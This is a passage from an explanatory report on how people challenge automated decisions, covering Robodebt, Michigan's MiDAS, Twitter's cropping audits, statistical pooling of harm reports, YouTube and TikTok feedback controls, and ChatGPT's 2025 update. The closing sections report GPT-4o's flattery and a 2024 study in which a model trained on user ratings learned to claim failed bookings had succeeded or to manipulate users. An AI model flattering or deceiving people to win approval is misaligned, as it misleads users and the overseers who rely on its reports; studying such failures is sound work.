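In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, whose judgment would be public and much harder to ignore than a tribunal decision. The department recalculated her debt within days. Deanna Amato brought a similar case in June. The Commission found that in both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. Correcting one person's debt can therefore help protect a faulty system, because the court may then have nothing to decide.

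The department now needed to know whether it would lose. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects and recommended getting an opinion from a senior lawyer, possibly the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal adviser. The request was delayed by five months, and the Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September. By October another lawyer had advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

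The minister learned of the Solicitor-General's opinion on 29 October, and on 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful soon afterwards. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* credits that finding with ending Robodebt, but averaging had already stopped. The prospect of a public defeat seems to have been enough to make the department obtain an authoritative answer to a question it had avoided for years.

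### Compensation and reform since 2020

A class action began on the day of the minister's announcement, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. A second settlement, in a case called Knox, provides further compensation. It covers about 125,000 people, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, the compensation might have reduced some people's benefits.

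The government accepted the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. A 2024 law replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. The Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the Commission wanted to revive, is working again and has published a *Social Security Issues Paper*.

Reform of automated decision-making has been slower. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework, with clear routes to review, plain explanations and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit automated systems. The government did not begin work on such a framework until July 2026, three years later. The Attorney-General is leading the work (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

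Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating judgements that call for discretion. Robodebt broke existing law, so new duties will help only if someone outside the agency can enforce them.

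Another automated welfare system is returning. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that some of the most severe penalties for breaking welfare rules would resume in late October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. Unlike with Robodebt, it suspended penalties for everyone, including people who had not appealed. The employment department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training, but advocates say it has not shown that it has fixed the problems.

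### Michigan's false fraud accusations

The US state of Michigan had a similar failure with its unemployment benefits. Its MiDAS system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The state later admitted that nobody had checked the system's results and that it had imposed large penalties automatically (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

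Bridge Magazine reports that a state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims found that 93% were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92%, apparently because only 8% of appeals upheld the accusation. That figure is the reversal rate among appeals, which could easily have been misleading about the accusations as a whole, but the wider review found almost the same rate.

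In Michigan, accused people could appeal, but the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not notified them properly, so many could not appeal in time. In Australia, people did appeal and win, but the system stayed unchanged.

Claimants filed a class action in 2015 over money the state had taken from them, including pay and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2022) reports that in 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. Some wrongly accused people did not qualify because the state had first taken their money before a cut-off date. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, and Ford School (2024) puts the wait at nearly nine years.

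### Should payment wait until a challenge is decided?

Repayment can't undo what happened while people were without the money. One woman declared bankruptcy after Michigan accused her of fraud. In Australia, the Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt debts, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. The department may have reviewed the individual case after some of the deaths, but they did not lead it to review the scheme.

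The Commission recommended that the government generally not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it. If the seasonal worker objected, she would keep her full benefit until a reviewer had decided. The government would then be the one waiting for money during a slow appeal, which would give it a reason to decide quickly.

The main objection is that people who really owe money could appeal just to delay paying. But delaying a debt like hers would cost the government little. If she did owe the $5,525, six months' interest at 4% would be about $110. Some people might also spend the money or become harder to trace, but the government can still recover debts from tax refunds and future benefits. It had already waited up to five years to ask for the money. Delay is harder to justify when it could put someone in danger, such as when a passenger has accused an Uber driver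 of assault.

A pause during appeals would also do nothing for people who don't appeal, including many of the 60% who did not respond in the pilot. To protect them, the department would have to obtain employers' fortnightly records before demanding money, as Carney directed it to do in one case.

Even that might not prevent every harm. The Commission describes another death that appears to have followed a letter about an income discrepancy. An accusation can cause serious harm before anyone has to pay, so departments also need to take care over how they word a first letter and whom they send it to.

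## Turning individual reports into evidence about a whole system

Hundreds of Australians won appeals against Robodebt without changing how the government calculated debts. Twitter users could not appeal against the software that cropped their photos, but in 2020 they tested it in public, where anyone could see the results, and within months they had persuaded the company to change it. When people can see only their own decision, as with a refused mortgage, someone has to collect their reports and work out what they show together.

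### How users tested Twitter's photo cropping

From 2018, Twitter cropped photos using a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people would look first. The model scored each part of a photo, and the software centred the preview on the highest-scoring point.

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), a study of how ordinary users investigate algorithms, describes a user who posted a screenshot of a video call between himself and a Black colleague in September 2020. The image preview showed only him. He swapped their positions and posted the picture again, but the preview still left his colleague out. Other users joined in. One put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, so users swapped the ties, but the preview still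 showed McConnell.

As one user pointed out, single examples can't show how often something happens, so another test used 92 pairs of faces from a research collection. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the company's own technical study, notes that this test used a plain white background and that the software favoured the Black faces.

Twitter had tested its image-cropping software for bias before introducing it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that the company joined two faces from different groups into one image, repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups, and found no racial or gender bias. Twitter admitted that it should have published the test.

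Two hundred trials were probably too few, because chance could easily move the result seven percentage points either side of 50% even if the software had no preference. The test could therefore have missed a smaller bias. Yee and colleagues reduced that margin to about one point by running 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, using photos of celebrities. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results.

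| Comparison | Group the software favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---:|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The users were right that the software favoured white people, but the best-known examples made the bias look more consistent than it was. The researchers suspected that contrast was part of the cause, because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds. When they scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed.

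Users had also complained that previews focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex and found that at most three in each hundred were cropped to focus away from the head, usually on something like the number on a sports shirt. The check was small, and they recommended a larger one.

Yee and colleagues argued that making Twitter's model treat groups equally would not be enough, because people still couldn't choose how they appeared. In 2021 Twitter began showing standard-sized photos in full on its phone apps, with an accurate preview for the person posting.

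Twitter also published its code and invited others to examine the analysis. In the *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, an outside researcher tested for a bias that Twitter had not measured and found that the software favoured cheap rooms over expensive ones but expensive objects over cheap ones.

### Why public testing worked

Unlike people who have been refused a loan, Twitter users could run a test in seconds, see the result immediately and repeat anyone else's test. They could also change one detail at a time, as borrowers could under Stewart's proposed right to test a lending model. The company also had an easy alternative, which was to show the whole photo.

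A complaint's success also depended on how much attention it got. In January 2019 a user noticed that Twitter's preview of a news story had cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men. Few people joined in, and the company changed nothing. *Everyday algorithm auditing* can't fully explain why the 2020 complaint drew more support, since the people who started the two complaints had similar numbers of followers. The Black Lives Matter movement may have made users more alert to racial bias in 2020. The number of people who join a complaint is therefore a poor measure of how serious the problem is.

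Users can also find problems that professional testers miss. One company spent months reducing racial and gender bias in software that writes captions for images. After release, the company learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into congratulations when they were addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users then tried more countries and found the same mistake for some of them.

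*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives two reasons why experts overlook such problems. Experts may lack the cultural knowledge to recognize them, and some failures appear only when people use a system in ways the experts didn't anticipate.

The 15 cases in *Everyday algorithm auditing* show how much users depend on being able to compare their experiences. Business owners who suspected Yelp of hiding their good reviews could discuss it on the site's own forums. Booking.com users who doubted its hotel ratings had few ways to talk to each other, and a researcher had to carry out a formal audit to get firmer evidence. Many of the 15 cases are famous, so they don't show how often users succeed.

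### Comparing a group's reports with its size

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a method for people who can't compare their experiences with one another. Anyone who thinks a particular system has harmed them can report it to a database. The administrator then checks whether any group sends more reports than expected for its size.

Suppose women under 35 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but send 20% of the reports. They are overrepresented by a factor of 2. Let μ₀ be a group's share of everyone the system makes decisions about, and μ its underlying share of the reports. The administrator picks a factor, β, and tests two hypotheses:

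- Null hypothesis: μ < β·μ₀
- Alternative hypothesis: μ > β·μ₀

β is how much overrepresentation the administrator will tolerate before raising an alarm. If she sets it at 1.5, she flags these women once she has strong evidence that their underlying share of reports is above 15%.

A flag doesn't yet show that the bank harms them more often, because they may simply be readier to complain. A group's overrepresentation is the product of two ratios:

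μ / μ₀ = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Relative risk is how often the system harms members of the group, divided by the average for everyone. Readiness to report is the number of reports for each harmful event, and the formula again divides the group's figure by the average. The administrator can't observe either ratio directly. But if she can assume that the group's relative readiness to report is at most b, then a flag at β implies:

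relative risk ≥ β / b

In an example from Dai and colleagues, no group reports at more than 1.25 times the average rate, so b is 1.25. If the test flags a group at β = 1.75, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, which means the system harms its members at least 40% more often than average. If b could be as high as 1.75, the same flag would not show that the group was harmed more often than average.

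### Checking after every report

The administrator wants to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so she checks after every report. Ordinary statistical tests limit the risk of a false alarm only for a single check at a time chosen in advance, and each further check adds to that risk. Someone who keeps flipping a fair coin and runs an ordinary test after every flip will eventually get a result that wrongly indicates the coin is biased.

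Dai and colleagues therefore use thresholds that limit the risk of wrongly flagging any group, however long the database runs. In their experiments, they set this limit at 10% and tried two kinds of test.

The simpler kind of test counts a group's reports and flags the group when the count exceeds the number expected at β by a safety margin, which grows as reports arrive. A cautious version guarantees the 10% limit from the first report. A quicker version uses a smaller margin, but its guarantee is approximate and holds only after many reports.

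The other kind works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with one imaginary dollar for each group, and before each report she bets that it will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β·μ₀. Each report multiplies her money by:

1 + λ·(x − β·μ₀)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1.

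For example, if women make up 10% of applicants, β is 2 and λ is 0.5, a report from a woman multiplies the money by 1.4, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If women actually send 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to make a profit. If they send 40%, one dollar typically grows to $290 after about 80 reports.

Reaching $290 would be strong evidence against the null hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 in a fair or unfavourable game is at most 1 in 290. An administrator who watches 29 groups and flags any that reach $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance (29 in 290) of ever raising a false alarm. The full test also adjusts λ after each report, betting more when earlier reports suggest that it will pay.

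### Young men and Covid vaccines

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database of suspected side effects. Covid vaccines increased the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. Doctors described individual cases in early 2021, and later studies confirmed which group was most affected. Dai and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, comparing 29 groups defined by age and sex. The table shows how many reports each test needed to raise an alarm at β = 2, and the date in 2021 when it would have done so.

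| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quick counting test | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Cautious counting test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |

The tests took longer to flag the boys partly because US regulators did not authorize a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for, whereas an administrator in January 2021 would have had many possible side effects to consider. The order of the reports was also favourable. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting test flagged a group by the hundredth report in about 80 of the shuffles, and the cautious counting test did so in only about 20.

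### A harder test with mortgages

The second experiment used 2019 data on about 183,000 people who applied for mortgages from three of the largest US lenders. Dai and colleagues divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning low debts compared with income. Journalists had already found racial disparities in the wider data set.

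No database of complaints existed, so the researchers simulated one in three ways. In the first, applicants with healthy ratios were the most likely to report a refusal, at 90%, and those with the worst ratios were the least likely, at 10%. In the second, everyone who was refused reported it. The third reversed the reporting rates of the first, so most reports came from people whose refusals did not count as harm.

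The table shows the betting test's results at β = 1.6, averaged over 100 random orderings. The third column applies the formula β / b to show how high β must be to guarantee a relative risk of at least 1.2.

| Who reports most | Highest b for any group | β needed to guarantee 1.2 | Reports before first flag | Relative risk of first group flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People with healthy ratios | 1.4 | 1.68 | 4,157 | 1.82 |
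| Everyone equally | 2.3 | 2.76 | 2,714 | 1.75 |
| People with poor ratios | 2.7 | 3.24 | 1,688 | 1.71 |

The betting test did better than its guarantee. A β of 1.6 was too low to guarantee a relative risk of 1.2 in any of the three simulations, yet lenders harmed the groups the test flagged first at least 70% more often than average. The quick counting test was less reliable. In the third simulation, it raised its first alarm after an average of only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05 because it had mostly found groups that complained more.

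A higher β gives stronger evidence but takes much longer. In the first simulation, the betting test took 638 reports on average at β = 1.2 and more than 16,000 at β = 1.8. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which does not increase the risk of a false alarm in these tests.

Even a correct flag would not prove discrimination, because the researchers counted refusals of people with healthy ratios as a share of the whole group. Suppose lenders refuse 10% of people with healthy ratios in every group. If 80% of one group and 40% of another have healthy ratios, the first group's rate of harm is 8% and the second's is 4%, although lenders treat similar people alike. An investigator would have to compare similar applicants before accusing a lender.

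### When some reports are false

Some people report harm that the system did not cause, either by mistake or on purpose. Dai and colleagues have a second formula that allows for this. It estimates the share of a group that the system harmed, without comparing the group's risk with anyone else's:

share harmed ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Here t is how often harmed members of the group report, and f is how often unharmed members do. Both are multiples of the average reporting rate for the whole population.

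Suppose 2% of all applicants send a report. In one group, 4% of harmed members and 2% of unharmed members send one, so t is 2 and f is 1. If the test flags the group at β = 1.5, at least 3% of its members must have sent reports. That is halfway between 2% and 4%, so the system must have harmed at least half the group. But if f were 1.5, the formula would give a minimum of zero, because false reports alone could explain the flag.

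In the vaccine experiment, the researchers assumed that f was at most 2 for every group, so they started with β = 2. Under that assumption, the flag for young men showed that some of their cases were real, but not how common the side effect was.

The formula works only if harmed people are more likely to report than unharmed people. If both are equally likely to report, the reports contain no information about harm. An administrator can't work out t and f from the reports alone, but she could estimate them by investigating a random sample of reports and asking a random sample of people who didn't report whether they had the same problem.

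### Campaigns and silent groups

A campaign can make a group look worse off than it is. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and has sent 100 of the first 1,000 reports, its expected share. Then 200 more members respond to an appeal on social media. The group has now sent 300 of 1,200 reports, or 25%, which is 2.5 times its expected share. The special thresholds don't prevent this, because they protect against false alarms caused by chance and assume that reports arrive independently.

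A campaign can also hide a problem. If the group had sent 200 of the first 1,000 reports, another 1,000 from everyone else would cut its share from 20% to 10%.

Even honest reports can mislead when they come from a campaign. A human rights organisation supported the 171 French drivers who complained about Uber. Someone using a database of complaints to compare countries might have concluded that Uber treated French drivers unusually badly, when they were only better organised.

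Language models also make it easier to send complaints. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to keep their submissions short. Reporting rates could become more equal if the models mainly help people who would otherwise have stayed silent, but the models also make false reports easier to write.

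A database could require a reference number from an actual decision and accept only one report per decision. This would keep out reports from invented applicants, but not exaggerated reports from real ones. It might also discourage people who are afraid to identify themselves.

| What the method assumes | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|
| The administrator knows each group's share of the people affected | A group that has recently grown may look overrepresented |
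| No group is more than b times as ready to report as the average | The test may flag a group that complains more but suffers no more harm |
| Harmed people report more often than unharmed people | The reports say nothing about how many people the system harmed |
| Reports arrive independently | A campaign can create an alarm or hide a real problem |

The method mainly guards against false alarms and can miss groups that are being harmed. Suppose a system harms one group twice as often as average, but the group's members are half as likely to report each incident. The group then sends exactly its expected share of reports, so the test can't detect the harm. Nursing home residents could be such a group, since insurers refuse them skilled nursing care unusually often and many are too frail to complain. The test also takes longer to flag a small group than a large one that is equally overrepresented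 in the reports.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules (Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the text in force since July 2026). Authorities must take complaints into account when they monitor the market. But the article does not entitle complainants to a decision on their own cases, or require authorities to look for patterns across complaints or record the information about groups that a statistical test would need.

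Some countries were slow to set up a way to complain. In August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so until then users have fewer grounds for complaint.

The European Commission's AI Office accepts some complaints directly. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* gives each complainant a reference number, and the office may pass a complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees. Complaints about other AI systems go straight to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

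Complaints about the same product could therefore be spread across several countries, with too few in any one to reveal a pattern. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that companies' own reports of serious incidents also go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

### Reporting problems with general-purpose AI

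A second proposal from the same research group, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), covers general-purpose AI such as chatbots. It calls for a permanent system in which people report their experiences, an administrator looks for patterns, and certain findings trigger action. For example, a hospital could collect reports about software that writes up doctors' appointments. If the software kept making mistakes about pregnancy complications, the hospital could restrict its use in maternity care and tell the supplier.

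The researchers contrast two existing American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This can correct individual cases, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. The officials who run VAERS look for vaccine side effects that appear unusually often, so they can discover a problem that no single report would prove.

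Users can pool some reports informally on social media, as they did when they objected to ChatGPT's 2025 update. But posts spread because they are funny or shocking, so the many serious faults that are neither are easy to miss, especially when they affect only a few users.

Chatbots are also harder to monitor than vaccines or mortgages. The administrator may not know in advance what kind of harm to look for, and most reports will be free text. Dai and colleagues suggest using language models to group similar reports, but this would not give the same guarantee against false alarms as the statistical tests.

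It also matters who collects the reports. A developer can see its own usage records and fix problems quickly, but it may ignore the findings or keep them secret. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companions, a few users said platforms had ignored or blamed them when they tried to report harm. An outside organisation is more independent, but it needs long-term funding and can't change the system. UberCheats, a browser extension that outsiders built to check on Uber, no longer exists.

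In June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A year later, in *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues presented a form for reporting faults in any AI system, with a demonstration version online. They had first compared 12 existing ways to report such faults. Only three let people stay anonymous, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know where to send a report.

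The FLARE-AI form has six required questions and shows further ones only when they are relevant. It can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while designing the form, and security researchers tried early versions on faults they had already found. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

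FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, but it keeps no central store of reports, so it does not detect patterns across them. The organisations that receive the reports would have to find those patterns, and they would need to recognise when several organisations had received the same report. To compare groups of users, they would also need to know how many people in each group use the system, which often only the developer could tell them.

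## Ratings and controls: YouTube's buttons and ChatGPT's 2025 update

When someone clicks "Not interested" on a YouTube video or gives a ChatGPT reply a thumbs-down, software uses the click, along with much other data, to choose that person's next videos or to train the next model. Nobody has to decide whether the user is right, whereas a user who appeals is asking for a ruling, like the one on the Czech photographer's photo.

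A rating takes only a second, so an operator can collect millions of them. But the operator can rarely tell from a rating what was wrong, and the user can't see how much weight the software gave it.

The software also learns from things people do for other reasons. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people shape their recommendations, identified six kinds of explicit feedback, such as marking a post "Not interested". It also identified nine kinds of ordinary behaviour that people used as deliberate signals and 13 that they did not intend as feedback. Someone may scroll past a video to influence their recommendations or simply because they were interrupted.

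### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a large experiment on whether YouTube's controls work. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to recommended videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. In four groups, the button secretly sent YouTube a message that differed by group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth had no extra button.

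Mozilla's experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and included 22,722 people. Of these, 6,147 rejected at least one video, and together they rejected 30,314, or about five each. Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model estimated it for the rest.

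Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that the most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with the button that did nothing, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. One person rejected a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough every week, and three months later YouTube was still recommending medical stories in the same style. In Mozilla's survey of more than 2,700 participants, 39.3% felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics.

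YouTube told Gizmodo that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable policy, and Mozilla accepts that one click doesn't have to suppress a topic forever. But a person who clicks "Not interested" can't tell whether she has rejected the video, the channel or the subject. Mozilla recommended labels that state the effect, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic".

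### Why another test ranked the buttons differently

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts instead of volunteers in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the political right. It then tried one way to remove that topic from its recommendations, 40 times in a row. The table compares the average fall in the topic's share of homepage recommendations with Mozilla's results.

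| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% for recommended videos, 45% for watched ones |

"Not interested" came last in Mozilla's test and first in the test with automated accounts, likely in part because the automated accounts were more persistent. They kept rejecting the topic and watched nothing else, whereas Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each and carried on using YouTube. Some volunteers probably watched videos like the ones they had rejected. This could have weakened the effect of all the buttons, but it should not have favoured one over another, because Mozilla assigned them at random.

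The two tests also measured different things. "Don't recommend channel" almost completely removed the channels the automated accounts had rejected, but YouTube kept recommending other channels on the same topic. If the videos most similar to a rejected one often come from the same channel, this button would do better on Mozilla's measure than on a measure of the whole topic.

Mozilla's results are probably a better guide to what an ordinary user can expect, while the automated accounts show what a very determined one might achieve. The second test was also small, with about 50 homepage recommendations for each combination of button and topic, so the fall in alt-right videos from 18% to zero after "Not interested" amounts to about nine videos. None of the buttons significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video.

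Many YouTube users don't know the feedback buttons exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed adult YouTube users in the US and estimated that 44% were unaware of "Not interested" and about 65% were unaware of "Don't recommend channel". Among people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested", 83% had used it. Low use of a control is therefore poor evidence that users are happy with what they see.

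### Does TikTok remember what users reject?

TikTok users have complained that the app doesn't remember their preferences after they press "Not interested". Levi Kaplan, a doctoral student, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that researchers could measure this. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app. They copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts, which then behaved differently, so any large difference in what TikTok showed them afterwards was probably due to their new behaviour.

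In the first test, all the accounts had a history of watching cooking videos. Two kept watching them, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not interested". Each pair then saw 400 videos in total.

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos among the next 400 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Watched them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The button brought cooking videos down to roughly the level a new account would see. The researchers then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten, and they worked about equally well in the other five.

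Next, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. For accounts that had skipped the videos, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 tests, meaning that they saw significantly more of it than accounts that were still skipping. For accounts that had used the button, it returned in five.

The accounts in those five tests had given TikTok new evidence of interest, so it had not simply discarded their clicks. Responding to new evidence might suit someone who has regained her enthusiasm for cooking, but it is worse for someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches a few betting videos on a bad evening. She may have meant "Not interested" as a lasting instruction, but the software seems to treat it as evidence about what she will watch, which later viewing can outweigh. Mozilla recommended that YouTube give users' explicit feedback more weight than their watch time, partly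 because people watch things they would rather not see again.

TikTok's button is also hard to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold on a video. Real users may get weaker results than the automated accounts, which rejected every video they recognised as on the topic. The results may also not last, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date.

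### Why better controls are hard to provide

More detailed settings require more work from users. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm‑based services*, notes that a recommendation system may pursue goals its users don't share, such as holding their attention. Users could correct this themselves if they could adjust the system's goals, but they would have to work out which recommendations are good for them and express that in terms the system can use.

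Suppose someone wants the news to leave her better informed and less anxious. The settings might let her choose how much weight to give to recent, popular or varied stories. She would need to know how each setting affects the stories she sees and which mix serves her aim. König worries that she would have to examine her own personality and values as measurable quantities. Control over the system would then extend the measuring of people that already makes many uneasy about such systems.

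This argument is strongest for broad aims such as wellbeing or a balanced view of politics. It is much weaker when someone wants no betting videos, because she already knows what she wants and the platform only has to offer a setting that removes them.

König also cites research suggesting that controls with no effect can still make users more satisfied. A platform therefore can't show that its settings work just by asking whether people like them. Mozilla's study avoided this problem by including a group with an inactive button, which let the researchers compare what YouTube recommended, whatever participants believed about the button.

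### How ratings helped to make ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how ratings entered the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave ChatGPT's replies.

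Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job to start a business with no customers. A new signal could change which reply the training favours.

| | Main signal | Ratings signal | Score from main signal alone | Score if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frank reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The frank reply still scores higher on the main signal, but the flattering one now has the higher total. OpenAI believes something like this happened when the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Its explanation is tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

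Several checks before the release failed to stop it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none specifically measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |

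OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the signals from users in trials were positive. But those signals also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside users' preferences between replies and how they used ChatGPT. If people tend to reward flattery, the fault that their ratings helped to create will look like an improvement in a trial that relies on those ratings.

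Complaints then helped to reveal the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that users found the updated model fawning. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring feedback and other signals. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

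In the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Neither account separates the effects of public complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring, so it is unclear whether the company would have acted as quickly without the complaints.

Thumbs-up ratings therefore helped cause the fault in the update, and written complaints helped expose it. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply, and she may enjoy each compliment on its own. A written complaint can describe a pattern, such as a model that praises every idea, and other users can check it against their own conversations. Users could also remember how ChatGPT had behaved a week earlier, whereas a gradual change would have been harder to notice.

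Restoring the old model corrected the system for everyone, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the flattering model's advice. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to block a release over staff's doubts even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people regret following bad advice, but some may remain satisfied with a model that always agrees with them.

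### What models learn when approval is the goal

Experiments had already shown that training on approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, the training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The experiments used about 128,000 situations of four kinds to start the conversations.

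In one kind of simulated conversation, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. A user who believes she has a ticket will give a good rating, because she rates what she knows at that moment.

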